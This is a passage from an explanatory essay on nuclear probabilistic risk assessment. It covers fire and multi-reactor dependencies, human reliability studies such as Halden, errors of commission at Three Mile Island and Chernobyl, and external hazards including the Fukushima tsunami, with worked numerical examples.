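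Workers were sealing gaps where cables passed through a wall below the control room. They used a candle flame to find air leaks, and the draught pulled the flame into the foam sealant. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables. It burned for about seven hours, partly because the plant's staff were reluctant to use water on electrical cables.

The two operating reactors shut down, but Unit 1 lost its emergency core cooling systems. Although these systems were meant to back one another up, the fire disabled them together by destroying the cables that powered and controlled them. Operators lowered the pressure in the reactor and used pumps outside the emergency system to keep the core covered with water. Neither core was damaged.

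The Reactor Safety Study had appeared in draft the year before the fire. According to Siu and colleagues, the final version, published months after the fire, gave only a cursory analysis of what the fire meant for risk. Analysts then developed detailed fire models and first used them in the industry's PRAs of the Zion and Indian Point plants.

In such a model, the analyst estimates how often a fire starts in each room, how likely it is to damage cables before being put out, and which equipment those cables serve. The event tree then treats all of that equipment as lost. Suppose one room in the example plant holds the cables for the grid connection and both generators. A fire starts there once in 1,000 years on average and has a 10% chance of destroying the cables, after which operators have a 10% chance of failing to restore power in time. Fires in that room then add 10⁻⁵ a year to the accident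 frequency. This is about 33 times the original total of 3 × 10⁻⁷, and more accurate failure rates for the generators would not have revealed it.

The frequency of fires is now one of the better-known inputs. *Database OECD/NEA FIRE* (Roewekamp, Beilmann and Werner, 2026) describes an international record of 606 fires in about 11,292 reactor-years, or one per reactor about every 19 years. About 11% of the fires occurred in combination with another hazard, such as an explosion or a flood. In a breakdown of 64 combinations, one hazard had caused the other in 61, the two had a common cause in two, and one was a coincidence. An analyst who treated fires and other hazards as independent would have missed 63 of these combinations.

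Most of the combinations did not significantly affect the plant's safety, but Roewekamp and colleagues treat them as important precursors and recommend including them in PRAs.

### Several reactors on one site

Failures at neighboring reactors can also share a cause. Analysts have traditionally assessed each reactor as if it stood alone. An early exception was the 1983 PRA for Seabrook in New Hampshire, which considered two reactors, although the owners never completed the second. Interest in assessing reactors together grew after the tsunami at Fukushima.

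The NRC has since assessed every major source of radioactive material at one American site with two nearly identical reactors. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues, 2025) lists modelling several reactors together among the areas where the team had to go beyond routine methods. It also cautions that the project simplified some technical questions and describes the plant as it was in 2012.

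*NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) reports a core damage frequency of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ a year for one reactor and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year for an accident that damages both. If the reactors were independent, the chance of damage to both in the same year would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, roughly 800 times lower.

To reach the higher figure, the team went through the combinations of failures that could damage one reactor and asked whether the same failures would affect the other. It gave each link a coupling factor, the probability that a failure at one reactor also occurs at the other. For one combination, the calculation is

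F₂ = F₁ × s × (c + q − cq)

Here F₁ is how often the combination damages one reactor, and F₂ is how often both suffer damage. The share of initiating events that affect both reactors is s, the coupling factor is c, and q is the chance that the second reactor suffers core damage independently. With F₁ = 10⁻⁶ a year, s = 1, c = 0.2 and q = 10⁻⁴, both reactors would suffer damage 2 × 10⁻⁷ times a year. Without the coupling factor, the figure would be 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

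The table groups the team's results by initiating event. The last column gives the frequency of damage to both reactors divided by the frequency of the event.

| Initiating event affecting both reactors | Events per year | Damage to both cores per year | Share of total | Chance that an event damages both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 53% | 0.4% |
| Loss of service water (cooling for equipment) | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 25% | 9% |
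| Loss of grid power | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 14% | 0.02% |
| Wind | 8.9 × 10⁻³ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6% | 0.009% |
| Selected fires | 5.2 × 10⁻² | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2% | 0.0006% |

Loss of service water is the rarest of these events but causes a quarter of the total. Shared equipment failures account for most of that quarter. The team had little data on how often such failures spread between reactors, so it used a generic coupling factor of 0.2 for most of them and 1.0 for some very large groups of components, including parts of the service water system. A factor of 1.0 means that if the parts fail at one reactor, they always fail at the other. For many earthquake failures, the team also assumed that matching equipment at the two reactors would fail together.

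Cooper and Kuritzky consider these choices conservative, and their simplified method can also overstate the result, so the estimate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ is more likely too high than too low for the hazards it covers. It does not include accidents during shutdown.

The accident record is too short to test the estimate closely. At the NRC's site, about 5.5% of the accidents that damage at least one core would damage both. The three major accidents in the worldwide count all happened at sites with more than one reactor, but only Fukushima damaged several cores. If 5.5% were typical of such sites, there would be about a 16% chance that at least one of three accidents would damage more than one core.

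Accidents become more frequent when redundant generators fail together. Dependence between the two reactors leaves the expected number of damaged cores at a combined 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, but more of the damage comes in double accidents, which can release more radioactive material and leave one site's staff with two emergencies. The single-reactor estimates can also be too low if each assumes that the reactor could use backup equipment that the other would need at the same time. The reactors at the NRC's site, for example, share an alternate source of electric power.

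The crews of the two reactors also have the same training and procedures. Cooper and Kuritzky report a general belief that such shared features improve safety, but acknowledge that they could also do harm. A mistake in a procedure could lead both crews to make the same error.

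## Human error and organisational failure

In the generator example, the operators have a 0.1 probability of failing to restore power in time. This is a human error probability, the estimated chance that people fail at a specified task when they have to do it. With shared generator failures included, the example plant's accident frequency is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Raising the operators' chance of failure to 0.3 raises the accident frequency to about 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

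### How analysts build the number

The analyst divides the task into steps, such as diagnosing the fault and acting on the diagnosis. Each step has a base rate, the chance of failing in ordinary conditions, which the analyst multiplies by factors for stress, shortage of time, poor training and misleading instruments. Suppose the base rates are 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. High stress doubles both, and confusing instruments multiply the first by five. The probability of failure is then 0.1 for diagnosis and 0.002 for action, or about 0.1 in total. An analyst who also thinks time is short, and triples the diagnosis figure, gets about 0.3. Another factor of five would give an impossible probability of 1.5, so some methods include a formula that keeps the result below 1.

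Many widely used methods still take their base rates from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a handbook published in 1983. The NRC has since developed a method that divides an action into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams. Its data come from plants, simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. A few methods, such as the NRC's ATHEANA and MERMOS from the French utility EDF, use no standard multipliers. Analysts instead describe specific ways a crew could go wrong and then judge how likely each one is.

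### The Halden experiment

Researchers tested human reliability analysis (HRA) methods on a full-scope control room simulator at Halden in Norway. According to the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, 14 licensed crews took part, and 13 teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions. The crews did not know the scenarios beforehand, and the staff who scored the crews had not seen the predictions.

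One pair of scenarios began with a burst tube in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. The crew had to find the damaged steam generator, isolate it, and cool and depressurise the reactor. In the other pair, the steam generators lost their water supply. The crew had to start "bleed and feed", which means venting the reactor through relief valves while pumping in cold water. Each pair had a simple and a complicated version. The table shows how many crews missed the target for each task, usually a time limit.

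| Task | Simple version | Complicated version |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the damaged steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The large differences came from missing or misleading instrument readings. In the complicated tube scenario, the radiation readings that normally reveal a burst tube were missing. In the complicated water-loss scenario, two of the three steam generators had faulty level gauges, whose readings never fell to the point at which the procedure calls for bleed and feed. The crews were also busy trying to restore the water supply, which the organisers had made impossible.

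Many analysts underestimated the hardest tasks. Most predictions for the complicated bleed-and-feed task were above 0.1, but a prediction of 0.1 would have been far too low, since it implies only about a 1 in 110,000 chance of seven or more failures among ten crews. One team had assumed that crews would diagnose the burst tube correctly once they began the emergency procedures, but half of the crews got that step wrong in the complicated version. Other teams described the right difficulties but did not raise their probabilities to match.

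The methods' predictions also differed from one another, by a factor of up to about 100 in the tube scenarios and about 10 in the water-loss scenarios, even after the NRC removed the highest and lowest prediction for each task. No method gave consistently pessimistic or optimistic predictions, so a regulator cannot choose one and assume that it will overestimate the risk.

The experiment was a much weaker test of predictions for easy tasks. When none of 14 crews failed, the 90% range for the true probability ran from 0.0001 to 0.13, which includes almost any figure an analyst might propose. Supporting a probability below 0.001 at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. The failure rates on the hard tasks do not apply directly to real plants, because the organisers made some tasks deliberately difficult, set strict deadlines and gave each crew one operator fewer than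 normal.

### Two teams, one method

At Halden, almost every method had only one team, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the method from that of the analysts. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a second experiment designed to separate the two. Nine teams made predictions for four crews on an American plant's training simulator. Two teams used each of four methods, and the ninth used a hybrid.

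All four crews failed the hardest task, which followed a loss of cooling water. Three crews failed a second task, and none failed the other two. Many teams again underestimated how difficult the hardest task was, although most ranked the tasks in roughly the right order.

For most tasks, estimates from two teams using the same method differed by a factor of about ten or less. A tenfold difference is still large. If one analyst estimated 0.03 for the generator example and another estimated 0.3, their accident frequencies would be 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

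Liao and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to choices the methods leave to analysts. Analysts had to decide how finely to divide a task, how long each step would take, how severe the stress was and whether a crew would notice its own mistake. In methods that depend heavily on time, a small change in the estimated time available could greatly change the error probability. The teams all agreed on which task was easiest but gave it very different probabilities, so they had no common base rate even for good conditions. Studying a scenario in more detail improved the analysts' understanding but did not reliably improve their estimates.

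*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports that some analysts had blamed their Halden results on being unable to visit the simulator or interview crews. In the American study they could do both. The predictions agreed somewhat better, but some teams had also learned from the Halden study, so the improvement cannot be credited to the visits alone.

### Recoveries and repeated errors

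Seven crews at Halden missed the first deadline for starting bleed-and-feed, but all seven started it before the simulated core was damaged. Every crew eventually found and isolated the damaged steam generator. A PRA that counted each missed deadline as an accident would have greatly overstated the risk.

Analysts had expected fewer recoveries. They usually assume that a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again, and they set the size of this effect with a formula from THERP. If *k* is the chance of failing the second task independently, the chance of failing it after a first failure is

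*a* + (1 − *a*)*k*

where *a* is 0, 5%, 14%, 50% or 100%, for zero, low, moderate, high or complete dependence. For two tasks that each fail with probability 0.01, the chance of failing both is 0.0001 with zero dependence, 0.0015 with moderate dependence and 0.01 with complete dependence.

The seven recoveries are strong evidence against high dependence in that scenario. With *a* at 50%, the chance of all seven crews recovering was less than 1%. With *a* at 14%, it could have been as high as one in three, so the result does not rule out moderate dependence. The crews had 25 more minutes, and the faulty gauges became easier to recognise once the real water was gone. The NRC recommends that analysts consider such new information instead of relying mainly on whether the same people use the same procedure in the same room.

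Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, found no documented basis for the percentages in THERP's dependency equations, which analysts have used for more than four decades. They calculated new percentages from trials with student operators on a simplified simulator. The new percentages ranged from 20% to 100% for eight example pairs of tasks, but each estimate came from only one or two trials in which both tasks failed. EPRI released a replacement method in 2025, according to Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*.

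### Newer simulator records

Training sessions now provide far more data than the two experiments did. *The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* describes an NRC system that collects operator training results because analysts had too few data. Korean researchers built a similar system, HuREX, which uses simulator videos and logs. In *SACADA and HuREX part 2*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2022) used both systems to estimate the chance that operators would fail at bleed and feed. The four estimates ranged from 0.019 to 0.061, which is close agreement by the standards of the earlier experiments.

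The agreement is weaker for the individual steps. Two of the estimates used the same SACADA records and the same three steps. For one, Chang counted sessions with similar conditions, while for the other, Nelson and colleagues counted only those with identical conditions.

| Step | Chang | Nelson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the reactor is losing its cooling | 0.013 | 0.0033 |
| Decide to start bleed and feed | 0.0034 | 0.053 |
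| Carry it out | 0.0024 | 0.0050 |
| Whole task | 0.019 | 0.061 |

An engineer using Chang's figures would improve the alarms, while one using the other set would improve training for the decision. Chang's estimates also depend on only seven failures in more than 1,700 recorded attempts.

All four estimates are compatible with the simple version of the Halden task, which none of ten crews failed, but far below the 70% failure rate in the complicated version. Training records can therefore establish failure rates for familiar emergencies sooner than for confusing ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that typical training does not cover conditions such as large earthquakes or control room fires. In the Korean data, operators gathering information normally made an error in about 1 of 2,300 small tasks, but even the ordinary pressure of urgent extra work made errors about 4.5 times as frequent.

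The Korean records also show that operators and their colleagues failed to catch 50 to 90% of such errors, depending on the type of task. Analysts had no data for most other ways of recovering from an error. The Korean bleed-and-feed estimate of 0.039, for instance, assumes that a later check in the procedure catches half of all failures. Without that assumption, it would be 0.078.

### Wrong actions

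Both experiments tested whether crews completed a required action in time. An error of omission is a failure to take such an action. An error of commission is a required action done wrongly, or an extra action that makes matters worse. Benjamin and colleagues note that PRAs usually leave out errors of commission because analysts do not anticipate them. The plant's procedures list the required actions, but no document lists every wrong action an operator could take.

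An error of commission can also disable a safeguard that the PRA counts as working. Suppose the operators in the generator example misread an alarm and stop both generators in one of every 1,000 losses of grid power. The chance of losing both generators rises from 0.00059 to 0.00159, and the accident frequency rises from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year, an increase that more reliable generators would not reduce.

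Operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made a similar mistake on 28 March 1979. The pumps supplying the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. The valve's light in the control room showed the electrical signal sent to the valve, not its position, so the operators believed it had closed. Emergency pumps started replacing the escaping water. But the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, was rising. The operators had learned to treat this as a sign of too much water, so they cut the flow from the emergency pumps. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve and stopped the leak, and about half of the core melted.

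Analysts had foreseen part of the Three Mile Island (TMI) accident. In 1983 the NRC's Robert Bernero said that practical uses of PRA "had anticipated a TMI-type event" (quoted in Lochbaum 2000, *Failing the Grade*). But Benjamin and colleagues note that the Reactor Safety Study had left out the poor instruments. A PRA could include the leak and still miss the accident if it assumed that working pumps would stay on.

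The Halden researchers gave seven crews a similar problem, a relief valve that kept leaking after the crew had closed it. None detected the leak within the five minutes allowed. When another version of the task made the fault clear, all seven dealt with it in time. Five minutes is a severe limit, and clearer signs would have appeared later, but the result suggests that the operators in 1979 were not unusually careless.

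On 26 April 1986, staff at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators took over. The reactor's power fell far below the planned level, and the operators withdrew most of the control rods to raise it. They had also disabled an automatic shutdown that would have stopped the reactor when the test began. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, graphite sections on the descending rods at first increased the power at the bottom of the core, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

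Risk analyses at the time left out errors of commission, in which operators take a harmful action rather than fail to take a necessary one. These errors explain the hours before the Chernobyl explosion better than they explain its last step, when the operators pressed the shutdown button. A conventional analysis would have covered the possibility that they failed to press it, but pressing it triggered the disaster. The cause was a design error in the control rods, which nobody had told the operators about.

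Over the worldwide record, these two accidents alone give a rate of roughly 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, twice the average American PRA estimate for all causes combined. The omission was large enough to matter, although two events give only a rough rate.

### Causes above the operator

Organisations had received warnings before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut the emergency cooling water, as operators later did at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse reactor was at low power, and its operators found the leak in time. Engineers at the manufacturer urged their company to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Soviet engineers had seen the control rods raise reactor power during tests at another plant in 1983, three years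 before Chernobyl.

Deferred maintenance brought the Davis-Besse nuclear plant close to a serious leak without any operator error in the control room. In 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining. Acid deposits had been visible for years, and the owner had persuaded the NRC to let the reactor run past the original inspection deadline.

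In *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* (2021), Ayoub, Stankovski and colleagues examined 1,250 events, including possible precursors, and found that human and organisational factors contributed about as much as technical ones. PRAs already include many operator errors, and one event can have several causes, so this finding does not mean that PRAs miss half the risk. How often investigators find an organisational cause also depends on how far back they look.

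Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that PRAs assume plants obey all safety rules, although owners reported more than a thousand violations a year. He also argued that PRAs assume workers make far fewer mistakes than experience shows. The simulator experiments support the second criticism for difficult tasks, but not for easy ones. The number of violations is weaker evidence, because many violations barely affect the chance of an accident.

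Defenders of PRA reply that failure data already include the effects of poor management. If a plant postpones maintenance and a pump fails, analysts count that failure when they calculate the pump's failure rate. Adding a separate penalty for bad management would count its effects twice.

The reply works for one component averaged over many plants. It works less well for a whole plant, because the same management affects both the equipment and the people. Suppose half of all plants like the one in the example are well run and half are poorly run, and the beta factor is 5% in both groups.

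| Plant | Chance that one generator fails | Chance of restoring power too late | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 0.005 | 0.05 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Poorly run | 0.015 | 0.15 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| True average of the two | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| PRA using average inputs | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

The PRA understates the average risk by only about a quarter, but it gives both kinds of plant the same risk estimate even though one is ten times as dangerous as the other.

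Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to include management quality in risk assessments by tracing how planning, maintenance and supervision affect several inputs at once. The calculation is easy once analysts know how much worse a poorly run plant performs, but it is hard to measure management quality before an accident reveals it, and then to show that the measure predicts failures. Until analysts can do that, a plant's own maintenance backlog and repeated faults are better evidence of its condition than an industry average.

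## Earthquakes, floods and other outside hazards

An earthquake or a flood can start an accident and disable the safeguards against it at the same time. Analysts describe the danger with a hazard curve, which gives the chance per year that shaking or flooding will exceed a given level. They pair it with a fragility curve, which gives the chance that equipment will fail at that level.

The analyst combines the two by dividing the hazard into bands, multiplying the frequency of each band by the chance of failure in that band, and adding the results. The table uses invented figures for an earthquake and gives shaking as a fraction of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity.

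| Peak shaking | Times per year | Chance that safety equipment fails | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 g | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1% | 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.2–0.4 g | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2% | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.4–0.8 g | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 30% | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Above 0.8 g | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 90% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

More than half of the total risk comes from shaking between 0.4 and 0.8 g, which occurs at this site about once in 37,000 years. Weaker shaking, on which seismologists have plenty of data, contributes little to the risk.

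Floods have a much steeper fragility curve. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), calls this a "cliff edge". Water just below a doorway does no harm, but slightly higher water can ruin everything inside. The accident frequency is then close to the frequency of floods above that height.

The example plant has 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ accidents a year when we include shared generator failures and a 0.3 chance that operators restore power too late. Suppose a flood comes once in 10,000 years on average, disables the grid and both generators, and leaves no way to restore power in time. The flood adds 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, which brings the total to about 1.05 × 10⁻⁴, some 350 times the first estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁷. Perfect generators and operators would now remove only 5% of the risk. If the flood were actually ten times as frequent as assumed, the total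 would be almost ten times as high.

### Beyond the record

Instruments have measured floods and earthquakes for decades, and most sites have written records going back a few centuries. An event that happens once in 1,000 years on average has a 67% chance of not appearing in a 400-year record.

Analysts fit a curve to moderate events and extend it to rare ones. Suppose floods on a certain coast exceed 3 metres once in 10 years and 5 metres once in 100 years. One analyst assumes each tenfold drop in frequency adds 2 metres, while another assumes it multiplies the height by 5/3. Both curves fit the record exactly, but the 10,000-year flood is 9 metres on the first and 13.9 metres on the second. For a plant 10 metres above the sea, the second curve makes flooding about 14 times as frequent as the first.

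Dam engineers have long tried to avoid this problem by designing for a "probable maximum flood". They take the worst storms on record in a region, increase the moisture in them to the physical maximum, move them over the dam's catchment and calculate the resulting flood. In principle, a dam that can pass this flood has no risk of failing from high water. But *Risk Analysis for Dam Safety Evaluation* (Stedinger, Heath and Thompson, 1996) points out that estimates of the maximum have changed as engineers collected more data, which undermines the claim of zero risk. Some existing dams could not pass the flood in the latest estimate.

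A PRA needs a frequency for a dam's maximum flood, and analysts have assigned it anything from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ a year. They then extend the frequency curve from the 100-year flood to the maximum flood. If a dam would fail in that flood, a frequency of 10⁻⁴ would alone give it about the ordinary failure rate of a large, mature dam, while at 10⁻⁶ the flood would hardly matter. Stedinger and colleagues also cite studies in which the choice of curve changed the ranking of possible repairs, so the error does not always cancel when options are compared.

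### The wave at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant had six reactors on Japan's Pacific coast. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), based the design tsunami on a single event, the tsunami from the magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile in 1960, which reached 3.1 metres at Onahama, a port 50 km south of the site. The licensed design height was still 3.1 metres in 2011. The natural ground stood at 30 to 35 metres, but TEPCO dug it down to 10 metres for the first four reactors, mainly to save on pumping seawater for cooling. It put the seawater pumps at 4 metres.

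The design relied on about 400 years of earthquake records, which included no great earthquake directly offshore. According to the IAEA, engineers outside Japan allowed for short records by assuming an earthquake larger than any recorded, at the closest possible point to the site, but Japanese engineers did not.

Later estimates were all higher. The table combines figures from the IAEA and from the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). Heights are measured from the Onahama datum, which is about 0.7 metres below mean sea level.

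| Year | Basis | Height at the shore | Height reached on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chilean tsunami of 1960 | 3.1 m | – |
| 2002 | Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method | 5.7 m | – |
| 2008 | Trial: magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 m | 13.7–15.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial: model of the tsunami of 869 | 8.7–9.2 m | No flooding of the main site |
| 2009 | Civil engineers' method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | – |
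| 2011 | Actual tsunami | About 13 m | Up to 15.5 m |

The 2008 trials followed two warnings. In 2001 geologists estimated that large tsunamis might strike Japan's east coast every 800 to 1,100 years, and the great tsunami of 869 had struck more than 1,100 years earlier. In 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. The civil engineers' method used a fixed list of earthquake sources based on past tsunamis, and the list included no source in the trench opposite the plant.

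TEPCO had also tried a probabilistic method in 2006, and estimated that a tsunami would exceed 10 metres at the site once every 100,000 to 1 million years. The resulting conference paper, *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan*, warned that a tsunami could exceed the design height. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011) describes the work as a trial of a method still under development, and the company told the IAEA that it had not taken the result as the real frequency.

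On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut every grid connection to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The three operating reactors shut down and the backup generators started. About 50 minutes later the main tsunami wave covered the ground around Units 1 to 4 with up to 5.5 metres of water. The water entered through doors, air intakes, hatches and cable openings, and ruined generators, batteries, pumps and switchboards. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted over the following days.

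At Units 5 and 6, four generators stayed dry but stopped because the wave had wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled them. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept running, and operators used it to save both reactors. Raju calculates that if each of the plant's 13 generators had an independent 10% chance of failing in a year, twelve would fail together about once in 100 billion years. A beta factor would have made that estimate far higher, but only a flood analysis could have shown that height above the sea mattered more than the number of generators.

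The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a wave of about the same height, yet its main site stayed dry because it stood at 14.8 metres. Its designers had also underestimated the tsunami hazard, using a design height of only 2 to 3 metres for the first reactor in 1970.

### Unknown, underestimated or not acted on

The official Japanese assessments did not include a magnitude 9 earthquake in the Japan Trench like the one that struck in 2011. That earthquake sent out several trains of tsunami waves, which reinforced one another at Fukushima Daiichi but not at its sister plant, Fukushima Daini, about 10 km away. The IAEA reports that nobody had anticipated this effect.

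However, an earlier trial calculation had already predicted a flood of the main site. Its height of 15.7 metres was very close to the 15.5 metres the water reached, but the match was partly luck. The trial assumed a much smaller earthquake and predicted at most 9.3 metres along the shore by Units 1 to 4, where the real wave was about 13 metres. Another trial, based on the tsunami of 869, predicted a lower wave, but one still well above the seawater pumps, which TEPCO had protected only against a wave of about 6 metres. The wave it predicted could have stopped the water-cooled generators without reaching the reactor buildings.

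The estimate of 10⁻⁵ a year for a wave above 10 metres was far too low. At that frequency, the chance of one in 40 years would have been 0.04%. Picking Fukushima because it flooded makes the wave seem more surprising than it was, but even across 50 independent coastal sites with the same frequency, the chance of at least one such wave in 40 years would have been only 2%. A PRA that used the estimate would also have made the plant look acceptable. Even if every such wave had melted a core, tsunamis would have added only 10⁻⁵ a year to the core damage frequency, a tenth of the American limit.

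*Scenario Tsunami Source Modeling and Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Method* (Sugino, Iwabuchi and Imamura, 2017) compares two tsunami hazard curves for a point off the Fukushima coast, both for the day before the 2011 disaster. The old model limited earthquakes to about the size of those on record, while the new one allowed neighbouring segments of the fault to break together. A wave as high as the one in 2011 had a frequency below 10⁻⁶ a year in the old model and about 10⁻³ in the new one. For a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, the old model gave a wave of 3 metres and the new one gave 16.

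The new model was developed with knowledge of the 2011 tsunami, so its agreement with that event is not an independent success. But extrapolating from earthquakes of magnitude 5 to 7 recorded between 1980 and February 2011 gave nearly the frequency that Japan's official seismologists assign to earthquakes like the one in March. Thirty years of smaller earthquakes were therefore more informative than the largest earthquake in the previous 400 years. The critical error was to assume that no earthquake could be larger than the largest on record.

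TEPCO gave three reasons for waiting: there was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, neither the civil engineers nor government planners assumed one there, and researchers had not settled the source of the tsunami of 869. TEPCO's own survey had found sediment from that tsunami north of the plant but none to the south. In 2009 it asked the civil engineers to review their earthquake sources, which was expected to take about three years.

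These are reasons to doubt the 15.7-metre estimate, but they did not justify treating the chance of such a tsunami as negligible during the review. The National Research Council found TEPCO's lack of urgency puzzling, because the company had acted quickly on earthquakes. After an earthquake damaged another of its plants in 2007, TEPCO built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Fukushima. Sealing doorways or moving spare equipment to higher ground would have been less disruptive than building a new sea wall. The council cautions that such measures might not have stopped the flooding, but they could have given operators more time.

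The regulator did not press TEPCO either. The Japan Times (2012) reported that both knew by 2006 that a large tsunami could flood the turbine buildings. TEPCO's president at the time later testified that nobody had told him. *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012) reported that regulators and utility officials met four days before the disaster to discuss a worst-case tsunami.

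TEPCO had estimated the tsunami's height but had not acted on it, and the only available estimate of its frequency was far too low. A better frequency estimate would have strengthened the case for action, but TEPCO could see without one that a credible wave could disable most of its backup power.

### Shaking beyond the design

The shaking at Fukushima also exceeded the plant's earthquake design values. Peak horizontal shaking at Unit 2 was 0.56 g, compared with an original design value of 0.25 g and a revised value of 0.45 g from 2008. Shaking at Units 3 and 5 also exceeded their revised values. TEPCO concluded that the shaking had not seriously affected safety, and the IAEA agreed, although water and radiation kept inspectors out of some areas. The IAEA credits this outcome to Japanese design rules, which also required buildings to withstand a steady sideways force of 0.47 g.

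Something similar happened at the North Anna plant in Virginia on 23 August 2011, when a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck about a dozen miles away. The chairman of the NRC said it was the first operating American plant to be shaken beyond its design level. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that regulators first thought the shaking might have been twice that level. According to the owner's figures in World Nuclear News' *Minimal earthquake damage at North Anna*, shaking at the most damaging frequencies exceeded the design level by an average of about 12% horizontally and 21% vertically. The plant lost grid power and shut down safely. In *The North Anna Earthquake* (2012), the NRC reported no damage to safety equipment.

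A single earthquake that exceeds a plant's design level is weak evidence that the hazard estimates were wrong. The IAEA cites studies from the 1990s which estimated that the design earthquake would typically be exceeded once in 10,000 years, with a range from once in 1,000 to once in 100,000 years. At the typical rate, a fleet of 60 sites has a 21% chance of at least one exceedance in 40 years.

The lack of damage matters for a PRA because errors in its two curves can offset each other. If strong shaking is more frequent than analysts think but equipment is also tougher, the estimated accident frequency may still be about right. Errors are less likely to offset each other for floods, because a generator that can survive twice its design shaking may still fail in a few inches of water.

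### The dispute over hazard maps

Governments use earthquake hazard maps to set building rules. *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) started a debate over the maps' accuracy after several disasters in places they had rated fairly safe. As examples, Stein and Friedrich (2014) cite the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, which happened on a fault mapped as low hazard, and the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, which produced much stronger shaking than the forecast for the next 10,000 years. They argue that nobody had tested the maps objectively. Frankel replied to the 2012 paper in *Comment on "Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it"* (2013).

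A single disaster is weak evidence that a hazard map is wrong. Among 1,000 cities far enough apart to have independent earthquakes, an average of one per decade should have shaking expected there only once in 10,000 years, even if every map is right. Geller's comparison for Japan is stronger evidence because it includes every earthquake since 1979 that killed ten or more people. All of them occurred in areas rated as low hazard, according to EARTH Magazine's *Assessing how well earthquake hazard maps work*. Deaths are an imperfect measure, though, because places rated safe may also have weaker buildings.

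A fairer test counts all sites, including those where little happened. One type of Japanese map shows the shaking that 5% of sites should exceed in 50 years, or about once in 975 years at each site. Edward Brooks, Stein and colleagues compared such a map with the shaking recorded since. Innovations Report's *Babe Ruth and earthquake hazard maps* reports that, by the most common measure, a map with the same hazard everywhere and maps with the hazards shuffled at random both did better. This is a poor result for the official map, although the measure checks only whether the right share of sites exceeded the forecast, so a map can score well with the danger in the wrong places.

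Later comparisons in several countries seemed to show the opposite error, because the hazard maps predicted stronger shaking than instruments or witnesses had recorded. Researchers traced the mismatch to the equations they had used to convert between the maps' units and those of the shaking data, not to a general fault in the maps. Even if the maps passed a test for shaking expected once every 975 years on average, reactor analysts would still have to extrapolate to shaking at least ten times rarer.

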